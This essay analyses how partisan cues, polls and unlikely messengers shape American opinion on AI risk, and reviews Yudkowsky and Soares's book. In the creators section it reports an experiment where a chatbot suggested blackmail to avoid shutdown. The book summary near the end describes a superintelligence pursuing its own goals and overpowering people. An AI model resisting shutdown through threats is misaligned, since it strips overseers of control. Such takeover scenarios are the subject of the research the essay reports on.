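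Cues are less powerful than this may suggest, because people who hear their leader's view can still respond to arguments against it. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) tested this with 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 short texts containing arguments and evidence. Each person answered on about five issues, for a total of 22,499 observations. The study varied whether people saw a text that went against their party leader's position, and whether they were told what that position was. The leader was Trump for Republicans and Joe Biden for Democrats.

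The leader's position often moved people more than the text did, but the text worked about as well whether or not people were also told the leader's position. People seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information and add them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of Republicans are worried about AI, that a warning would raise this by 6 points and that Trump's denial would lower it by 10. If people add the two up, 46% of those who hear both will be worried. If the denial stopped the warning from having any effect, 40% would be.

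Everyone in the experiment saw the argument. Outside it, a Republican who learns of Trump's view from a sympathetic news channel may never come across the warning in any detail. The result is still encouraging for people who warn about AI, since it suggests that Republicans who hear the argument will not dismiss it simply because Trump has.

### The party gap before September

Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans when Trump posted. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share who say they are more concerned:

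| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 (June) | 56% | 49% |

Republicans were 13 points more worried than Democrats in 2023 and 7 points less worried three years later, a 20-point swing that was not caused by the September posts. Most of it came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed. Expectations about jobs reversed in a similar way. In 2024 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (70% to 58%), but by 2026 Democrats were more likely to (75% to 68%).

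Worry about extinction followed a pattern related to the one in Pew's question about daily life. In a survey of 20,810 adults in April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Liberals and conservatives hardly differed then, at 42% and 45%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the latest figures at 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Conservatives were about as worried as three years earlier, so the gap came from increased worry among liberals.

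Trump may still have helped to cause the earlier shift. Basu describes him as an enthusiast for rapid AI development from the start, so voters had been getting a milder version of the cue since he returned to office in January 2025. The timing fits an effect on Democrats better than one on Republicans. Republican concern had already fallen by 4 points by 2024, while Democratic concern did not move until 2025 and then rose by 10 points in two years. This looks more like Nicholson's result, in which the opposing party moves away from a leader's position, than like Republicans following their leader. But Democrats had other reasons to worry about AI, and the Pew series can't separate those from dislike of Trump.

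### Polls taken around the posts

To measure the effect of the posts, pollsters would have had to ask the same question shortly before and after 14 September and report the answers by party. In the autumn polls, they mostly asked different questions, each only once.

Trump posted in the middle of fieldwork for the best-known poll, which Public First, a London research firm, conducted for Politico among 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results by 2024 vote. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, while 27% and 29%, respectively, saw a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the poll to mean that most Americans believed the AI leaders' warnings. But people who see a "moderate"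 risk are not necessarily terrified, and a single poll can't show that the leaders persuaded anyone.

The remaining polls came afterward. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an unnamed pollster's online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers 18–21 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes a poll that the Associated Press and the research center NORC released on 8 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers 1,000 likely voters in Georgia.

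| Poll | Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Politico (by 2024 vote) | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | Safety is the top priority | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
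| AP-NORC | released 8 October | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (Georgia) | 7–15 October | Government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% | 21 |

The gap seems to grow from 7 points in June to about 25 in October, but changing the question can move it by about as much as Trump's posts supposedly did. In the October ABC poll, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 16 points more likely to see a high risk of extinction, and 30 points more likely to see a high risk of greater inequality. Politico's poll found no gap on whether AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but a 14-point gap on pausing its development (58% to 44%).

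YouGov's own polls differ on how partisan the issue is. It polled 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that opinions on the subject did not closely follow party. The YouGov survey in the table began on 18 September and found Democrats almost twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks very serious.

Chance also limits what the polls can show. A poll of 1,000 adults might include 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans. Comparing the party gap in two such polls involves four percentages, each with its own sampling error, so

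smallest detectable change in the gap ≈ 2.8 × √(4 × 0.25 / 350) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 points. The posts could have lowered Republican concern by 5 points without any of these polls being able to show it.

### Comparing unlike questions

Comparing overall levels of worry can mislead in the same way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Within weeks, 33% of respondents to the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction. Both figures can be accurate, because many people are somewhat concerned about things they think unlikely. It would also be a mistake to infer a 27-point rise from YouGov's 46% in 2023, because Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than YouGov's "will cause the end of".

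Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI was 52% in *Trump and AI*, a September poll, and 67% in the AP-NORC poll three weeks later. Disapproval may not have risen, because 29% of voters in the September poll were not sure, and 73% of those with an opinion disapproved.

Three polls in a month disagreed on which party voters trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), published the day after Trump's posts, reported a small Republican edge in a poll by *The New York Times* and Siena College. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, neither party had much of an advantage, and about four in ten people trusted neither. Someone who saw only the first two polls could have concluded that the posts lost Republicans their edge within a week.

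When Quinnipiac repeated a March question in September, 53% of Americans thought that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But the total could have stayed flat because Democrats grew more worried while Republicans grew less so.

Even perfect tracking polls by party would not separate Trump's effect from that of Coxon and Amodei, whose warnings came in the same fortnight. The usual remedy is to subtract the change among Democrats from the change among Republicans. That works only if Trump's posts did not change Democrats' views, and Nicholson's experiments suggest they would have.

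The polls do rule out a mass Republican shift to the president's position. In the two days after his first posts, 73% of Republicans still said that safety should come before innovation. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development, and 9% were opposed. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, at least about 70% of them did not object, even if every opponent was a Republican.

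### Why a cue may fail

Many Republicans may not have known where Trump stood on AI. In the poll *Trump and AI*, 42% of them thought that he put innovation first, 28% thought that he put safety first and 30% were not sure. Barber and Pope told their participants Trump's position, but voters ordinarily have to notice it themselves. Much of Trump's general popularity had not carried over to AI. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but 40% approved of his AI policy. Most of the others were undecided and only 18% disapproved, so he still had many supporters to win over.

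Voters who did notice Trump's posts also had conflicting cues from Kennedy, Abbott and Bannon. When leaders of the same party disagree, loyal voters can follow the one they already agree with.

Events can also outweigh a denial. People can understand that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without a theory of superintelligence. In the Engagious dial tests, the Hugging Face attack seemed to worry audiences more than the executives' warnings had. This fits the ABC poll, in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, including majorities of both parties. The parties differed most on inequality, which they were arguing about long before AI.

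Anger about data centers is the most firmly rooted because people can see the buildings. Opponents in Georgia mentioned the environment, life near the sites, and water and electricity use. In the *New York Times* and Siena poll, which Stan cites against Trump, 61% of likely voters opposed building data centers for AI, including 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats. A Georgia poll a month later also found 47% of Republicans opposed, though a state poll and a national one can't establish a trend. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican who jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend, told *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that data centers were "necessary evils" and needed policing.

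Trump called opposition to data centers and fear of extinction from AI parts of one Democratic hoax. People can oppose a data center without fearing extinction, and combining the two may have been a mistake. A Republican who is annoyed about her electricity bill knows that Democrats didn't make it up, and she may then question the rest of what he said.

### Climate change and slow cues

Partisan cues can take years to work, as they did on climate change in the United States. In Gallup polls in the late 1990s, a little under half of each party said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Voters had heard the same positions from the same politicians and broadcasters for a decade, and a person's view of climate change had become a sign of party loyalty.

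Basu notes that Trump himself listed AI doom alongside climate change as a hoax. Pew's figures suggest that opinion on AI is splitting as fast as opinion on climate change did, or faster, although the Republican share has stayed near half. But AI has no equivalent of the oil and coal industries, which had reason to fund doubt year after year. Several of the largest AI companies are giving the warnings themselves, while others, such as Nvidia, dispute them. The harms from AI may also arrive sooner and be easier to recognize, since a hacked hospital would be harder to deny than a fraction of a degree of warming.

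If the climate pattern holds, a poll taken a week after the posts was bound to find little effect, and the polls that matter will be those taken over several years.

### What the midterms can show

Democrats won a sweeping victory in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, Edwards-Levy (2026) describes a coalition united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most, so the result does not show that voters punished him for dismissing the danger of AI.

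AI probably decided few votes. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. The September news may have raised the 6%, and data centers featured in several major races, but when so few voters rank AI highly, election results are weak evidence of what they think about it. A better test would compare Republican candidates who repeated the word "hoax" with similar candidates in similar districts who did not.

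### The cost of a politician's support

Politicians who warn about AI can hurt their own cause by making it look like their party's issue. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, two political scientists who studied decades of climate news, have argued that Republicans became skeptical of climate change largely in reaction to prominent Democrats, whose views filled the coverage, and less because Republican leaders told them to. In 2006, Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, made the best-known film about global warming. He probably informed millions of people, but he also signaled to Republicans that global warming was a Democratic issue.

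Bernie Sanders's September proposal to ban superintelligence and Trump's rejection of it made it easy for voters to take sides by party. Hinton's Senate briefing did not help, because nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. Their victory will give Democrats more say over what Congress investigates, so even more of the official warnings may come from them.

Democrats can't simply keep quiet about AI risk, because laws need sponsors. A better option is to share sponsorship with a Republican, as the Democrat behind the House kill switch bill has done. A Republican's warning should also persuade more people than a Democrat's, because counter-stereotypical messengers are more persuasive, and it is better evidence. Sanders has spent his career criticizing large corporations and would probably attack AI companies whether or not they endangered anyone's life, so his warning has a likelihood ratio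 close to 1. Kennedy's warning is stronger evidence because he risked annoying a president of his own party.

Trump's denial is similarly weak evidence. He has also called the Epstein files and complaints about the cost of living a "hoax", so he would probably have used the word here whether or not the warnings were true. But his posts also asked, reasonably, why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. One possible answer is that they believe their own warnings.

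## The 2025 superintelligence statement and its unlikely signatories

On 22 October 2025, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, signed the same statement as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute, begins "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories want the ban to stay until scientists broadly agree that the technology will be developed safely and remain controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Almost a year after Bannon signed, Trump called fears of AI a hoax.

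Hardin (2026), writing for the institute, names the best-known signatories in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was the top US military officer under George W. Bush and Obama. They also include the former Irish president Mary Robinson, two evangelical leaders, the actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

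Such different people could agree partly because the text leaves a lot open. It doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and as long as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about the basics, the ban could last indefinitely. Russell nevertheless described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatories also had different worries. Robinson wrote about human rights and inequality, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertisements. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signatory expects a catastrophe.

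### Signatures, headlines and effects

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and People Matters, citing NBC News, reported more than 800. The Future of Life Institute had over 15,000 by that evening. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety later put the total above 50,000, and by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015. The institute had invited the public to sign, so the growth shows how many supporters it reached, not whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

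The celebrities attracted the press. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the prince before the Nobel laureate in its headline. AFP opened its report with Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Bannon, and mentioned Hinton only later.

Evidence that the statement affected public opinion is much weaker. The institute released a poll with the statement, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current, unregulated approach. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent. The interviews ended on 5 October, before the launch, so the statement can't have influenced the answers.

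In Politico's September 2026 poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue it, according to Kommersant's Russian report. The question was different, and by then people had also heard about the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call to slow down. No government has adopted the ban. Bernie Sanders has proposed one in Congress, but there is no clear evidence that the statement prompted him.

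### Why an unlikely speaker can be convincing

The pollution experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken showed that listeners suspect less bias in a speaker who takes an unexpected side. The political scientist Randall Calvert made a related argument with a formal model, in which an adviser with a known leaning gives the most useful advice when he recommends against it.

The likelihood ratio shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rumor damages the Democrats and a listener thinks it is 50% likely to be false. A Democratic politician would deny it with probability 0.9 if it were false and 0.6 if it were true. A Republican would deny it with probability 0.2 if it were false and 0.02 if it were true. The Democrat's denial is 1.5 times as likely if the rumor is false as if it is true, so it should raise the listener's belief that the rumor is false from 50% to 60%. The Republican's denial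 is 10 times as likely if the rumor is false, so it should raise that belief to 91%.

*Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested this with a real rumor. In 2009 the Republican Sarah Palin claimed that Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" of officials to decide who deserved care. In May 2010 Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults online and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group read nothing. The others read a news story containing the rumor, either alone or with a correction from the associations for doctors and retired people. Two versions added a quotation to that correction, either from Senator John Isakson, a Republican, or from Representative Earl Blumenauer, a Democrat.

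Berinsky then asked whether the reform required elderly patients to discuss options such as euthanasia with officials. Of those who answered, 55% had also passed two attention checks, and he tried to reinterview this 55% a week later. The table gives the percentage in each group who rejected the rumor.

| What people read | Everyone | Attentive people | Interviewed twice: at once | Interviewed twice: a week later |
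| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50 | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Rumor only | 45 | 46 | 43 | 43 |
| Rumor and neutral correction | 57 | 60 | 58 | 51 |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58 | 69 | 68 | 58 |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54 | 60 | 61 | 53 |

Among attentive people, the Republican's quotation raised rejection by 9 points more than either the neutral correction or the Democrat's quotation. Both differences could be due to chance, though the difference from the neutral correction is close to significant. With about 175 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. The Republican was the most effective speaker among both Democrats and Republicans, which a simple party cue can't explain, but these subgroups were even smaller.

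In the full sample, Isakson's quotation had almost no extra effect, probably because many people skimmed the story and missed his name at the end. The gains had also faded a week later, when people who had read his correction were about as likely to reject the rumor as people who had read nothing.

Political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs ran a better-controlled comparison on climate change, which they describe in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog. They showed 1,338 people an article in which a Republican politician denied the scientific consensus. Some read only the article, while others also read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The corrections used the same figures and almost the same wording.

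Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the correction when it came from a Republican. On whether climate change is serious, the Republican source moved opinion by up to 15% more than the scientists did. Democrats also agreed with the science more when a Republican corrected the article than when a Democrat did. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who support climate science are persuasive because their support is rare and may be politically risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* (2018), Benegal and Scruggs also describe such a statement as "surprising" to people of any party.

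The 15% effect is the largest of several comparisons, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller one. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, or about 67 for each version of the article.

### How far the experiments apply to AI

Isakson and the climate scientists were correcting claims that experts could check. The health reform law did not contain death panels, and more than 97% of climate scientists agree about warming. Warnings of AI catastrophe are forecasts on which leading researchers disagree, so a surprising messenger can't settle the question by pointing to a text or a consensus. He may influence listeners more because they have little else to go on, and he would influence them even if he were wrong.

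Surprise also depends on knowing what a speaker would normally say. By 2018 most Americans knew where Republicans stood on climate change. In early 2025 liberals and conservatives rated AI scientists almost alike, and Bannon's signature that October contradicted no obvious party position. Trump's posts changed this, and a Republican who warns about AI is now contradicting the president. The same warning has therefore become more surprising and politically riskier for the speaker.

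Berinsky's results also suggest that a Republican who answers Trump should avoid repeating the charge. In a second experiment, with 1,000 people in October 2010, he had some readers of the rumor read it again by asking them to identify who had made a remark about officials pulling "the plug on Grandma". These people were less likely to reject the rumor, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Someone who opens with "AI risk is not a hoax" may mainly remind listeners of the word "hoax".

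### Bannon and Bernie Sanders

In the week of Trump's posts, Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same conference. Sanders called for a pause on AI development and Bannon made a similar case, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*. Neither man has reason to help the other's party, so the warning is harder to dismiss as a Democratic plot.

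Bannon and Sanders have both spent years attacking wealthy elites and large corporations, and Bannon told the audience not to trust "anything" that AI oligarchs say. Each would probably oppose the AI companies even if their products were safe, so their agreement rules out party loyalty as a motive but not hostility to big technology companies. A warning from a Republican who usually defends business would be better evidence. Senator Ted Cruz came closer to that when he told a hearing that week, "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't". But he was opposing the companies' request for relief from competition law, so he may have been mocking their warning rather than endorsing it.

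An alliance like this can also lose supporters. A Democrat who sees Bannon's name may conclude that the cause is disreputable, and a Republican may conclude the same from Susan Rice's. Since distrust generally weakens a message more than prestige strengthens it, a list that includes someone for everyone to dislike may be less persuasive than it looks, even if everyone also finds a favorite on it. Berinsky found a hint of this. Among attentive people, 46% supported the health reform after the neutral correction and 37% after the same correction with a Democrat's quotation added. The Democrat's facts were right, but his name may have reminded people that Democrats were behind the law.

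Unlikely signatories also become less surprising over time. Bannon and Beck signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025, and by the following spring both had endorsed the institute's declaration of AI policy principles, alongside Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. By the September conference, people who followed the subject expected Bannon to be there. His later appearances add little evidence, except that he kept his position after Trump made it awkward. They can still surprise people who haven't heard him on AI, and most Americans probably haven't.

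### Pope Leo XIV and the clergy

Religious leaders speak with authority on moral questions, such as whether a company may take risks with everyone's life for the sake of new medicines. A bishop may have thought about such questions more than an engineer has, but must rely on the same scientists as everyone else to judge whether anyone could control a superintelligence, which is a technical question.

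Two evangelical signatories, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore, made different kinds of claims. Kim warned against racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters", a moral judgment within his competence. Moore made a technical claim, describing superintelligence as machines that "nobody knows how to control". Many researchers agree with him, but his saying so doesn't make it more likely to be true. He may still be a valuable messenger, because white evangelicals mostly vote Republican and some will listen to a pastor when they would ignore a Democratic senator.

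Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, also signed the statement. Pope Leo XIV's call for moral discernment was the most popular statement in Toscano and Stone's survey, but voters saw it without his name. A call for discernment is also easy to agree with, and a papal call to ban superintelligence would be a much harder test. It might persuade many Catholics, but it might also convince those who disagree that the Pope should keep out of technology policy.

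### Celebrities

A signature from a celebrity without relevant knowledge adds almost no evidence about the danger. If Prince Harry signed because Hinton and Bengio had convinced him, his signature should not further change the view of someone who has already taken their warnings into account.

Celebrities can also get the argument wrong. Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power "that we could neither understand nor control". But the institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which leaves open whether people could control it. Hinton and LeCun disagree mainly about this question, which Fry treats as settled by definition.

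Celebrities do bring an audience. Many people who read about Harry's signature would not have opened an article about a computer scientist. It is less clear whether those readers believe the warning. A likable speaker can sway people who aren't thinking hard about a subject, as in Chaiken's experiment, but such changes tend to fade. Hollywood's low trust score on AI is another reason for doubt. No published experiment seems to have compared an actor's warning about AI with a scientist's.

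Celebrities have better standing on the statement's demand for public support, because people don't need expertise to accept or refuse a dangerous technology. An actor's refusal counts the same as anyone else's, but a few hundred famous people are a poor sample of the public.

### The executives at the Yale forum

The heads of companies outside the AI industry buy AI rather than sell it, so they don't gain from making it sound powerful, and they stand to benefit if it makes their businesses cheaper to run. But running a manufacturer doesn't teach anyone how an AI system might escape control.

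In the week of Trump's posts, the Yale School of Management held a private meeting in Washington for dozens of leading executives, including the heads of Motorola Solutions, the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning. The Indonesian news site jabarpos.id relays *The Wall Street Journal*'s report on the meeting. In a quick anonymous poll, 93% of those who responded said that Trump was wrong to call the catastrophic danger of AI a hoax, and 88% wanted him to raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was due at the White House the following week. About three quarters expected him not to push for shared limits.

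The 93% who disagreed with Trump may include executives who worried only about hackers. According to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he had dismissed together, as a hoax, AI taking over the world, AI destroying humanity and "all other things bad". The relayed account doesn't give the number of respondents. If there were 30, 28 of them disagreed with him.

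At an earlier event, Yale had asked chief executives more directly about extinction. *Chief Executive* reports that 42% expected that AI might destroy humanity within five to ten years, while 58% were not worried. The questions are so different that comparing the 42% with the 93% would exaggerate any change.

The executives' disagreement with Trump was also less surprising than it seems. Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025) describes a Yale gathering in Washington a year earlier, where 70 executives answered a similar survey. Many privately thought his policies were hurting business but kept fairly quiet in public for fear of retribution. Executives who already disagreed with the president on trade would probably have contradicted him on AI more readily than others.

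The meeting's organizer, the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, is a better example of an unlikely messenger. In Fortune (2023) he complained that "commercial hype and paralyzing societal alarmism" made it hard to see how companies were really using AI. Three years later he reported that the executives thought the danger was real.

Anonymity made the poll more honest, because respondents had no reason to please Trump or the press. It also made the poll less useful to campaigners, because nobody can quote the respondents and they gave up nothing by answering. Chris Layden, who runs the staffing company Kelly, was one of the few who spoke publicly. He said that the country should take both the dangers of AI and the risk of losing to China seriously, which is far milder than what Coxon or Hinton say. If the head of Corning made the same argument to Trump in person, it would be much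 stronger evidence of conviction than his anonymous vote.

### Creators with sponsors

AI safety groups have also recruited people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, describes the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, an eight-week program for about a dozen experienced video makers, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about novels. During the program, 60% of their output had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has separately funded 30 projects and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month.

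The groups do this because they have few viewers of their own. The YouTube videos of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew a little over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. A video it paid a creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Creators also reach people whom researchers don't. Janet Oganah, a fellow who was born in Kenya and lived mostly in London, mostly covers AI and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women, many of them from the African diaspora.

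Viewers may trust a creator they have followed for years more than a professor they have never heard of, though nobody has measured this for warnings about AI catastrophe. But the competition for views rewards the most frightening version of a story. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

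Payment makes a creator's warning weaker evidence, because a sponsor can pay for a video whether or not its maker is worried. Hank Green, co-creator of SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views, and he had interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship. Green was being honest, but anyone who took the sponsored episode as a sign that he was alarmed had misread it.

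The money also makes the movement easy to attack. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump already accuse the safety movement of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Some of the movement's most influential donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in the company. A viewer who learns this could suspect that a creator's warning is an advertisement for Anthropic's chatbot.

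Discovery of the undisclosed payment would probably do more lasting harm to the creator than to the argument. Sleeper-effect experiments show that an argument can regain some of its influence after its source is discredited, but they used a single text. A creator's audience comes back every week and may remember the payment each time. Naming the sponsor in the video would immediately make it somewhat less persuasive, but opponents would then have nothing to reveal.

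## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the question of credentials

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree and has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. Born in 1979, he left school before high school because of poor health and taught himself. Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* that the institute Yudkowsky founded in 2000 originally aimed to build a superintelligence. He soon became more worried about the risks, and the institute changed direction with him. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. Collier thinks most people who work on AI safety chose the field in some way because of Yudkowsky.

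In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who has a bachelor's degree, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies grow AI systems through training instead of writing them line by line, so nobody can specify what a system will want.
2. A system that becomes very good at hard tasks will pursue goals of its own, and these will almost certainly differ from ours.
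3. A superintelligence with such goals would want the resources people live on and would win any conflict over them.
4. People can't learn from their mistakes with a superintelligence, because the first serious one would kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, with strikes on rogue data centers if necessary. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts them above 95%. Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, says 10%.

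### What the reviewers argued about

Five of six substantial reviews assess the book mainly on its reasoning, although at least three mention Yudkowsky's schooling or his fan fiction.

Watkins (2025) calls Yudkowsky "not, however, a serious person" in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review for the *New Statesman*. He mentions that Yudkowsky left school, wrote 661,619 words of Harry Potter fiction and received early funding from Peter Thiel. He traces Yudkowsky's fear of AI to a fear of death, quoting what Yudkowsky wrote when his brother died at 19. Watkins says little about how AI works, and writes near the end, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all".

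In *The end is nigh*, a review for *The Spectator*, Ball (2025) says that people who scream that the sky is falling can usually be ignored, but that Yudkowsky deserves a hearing because he influenced the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. He also mocks Yudkowsky's fan fiction. His main objection is that the book never explains how today's systems would lead to a superintelligence, or why safeguards would inevitably fail. He also complains that it makes "huge, confident recommendations" about military strikes, although Yudkowsky and Soares admit to stepping outside their expertise. This last complaint is a fairer use of credentials than Watkins's, because it is limited to a subject on which they have no special knowledge.

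Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says in one clause that Yudkowsky dropped out of high school, which he never attended. The rest of the review attacks the book's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. It argues that under this definition any sufficiently intelligent system will try to shape the world, whereas Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it.

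Collier is worried about superintelligence herself. She thinks the book's conclusion depends on AI leaping from below human ability to far above it, and she objects that the book barely defends this idea. She also argues from Yudkowsky's record, noting that he doubted for years that neural networks would get far and kept the same conclusions when they did.

In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper sets Yudkowsky's character aside because "the only question that matters is whether or not the book is correct". She finds two premises that the book relies on but hardly argues for. One is that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly without also giving it long-term goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

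The sixth is by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the book, summarizes Marcus's review in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus agrees that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people want, but he doubts that a superintelligence would inevitably turn on people or beat them.

In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book to a Scientology manual. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker rejected their expertise but considered them earnest, calling them "not grifters" but "just wrong".

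Supporters also made arguments about the people involved. In a blog post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson writes that since he failed to see as far ahead as they did, "the least I can do is ...". Aaronson is a computer science professor deferring to Yudkowsky, who never went to college. Mowshowitz thinks that "fears about credibility or respectability" motivate many attacks on the book. This argument concerns the critics' motives and doesn't answer Collier or Piper, who explain which steps in the book's argument they find weak.

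### When it is reasonable to ask for a degree

A listener who can't follow the argument can treat a credential as an easily checked sign that other people have tested the speaker's knowledge. She can reasonably give a professor of computer science more weight than a stranger on the internet. But no degree covers superintelligence, and the people with the most relevant degrees disagree about the risk. Yudkowsky has some recognition from academics. The leading AI textbook discusses his proposals, and he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a chapter for a Cambridge University Press handbook.

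A listener who ignores everyone without a doctorate still hears the warning from Hinton and Bengio, but she loses the case for raising the estimated risk from 10% to 99.5%. She is sensible to doubt the higher figure, because she has little besides the word of Yudkowsky and Soares for it.

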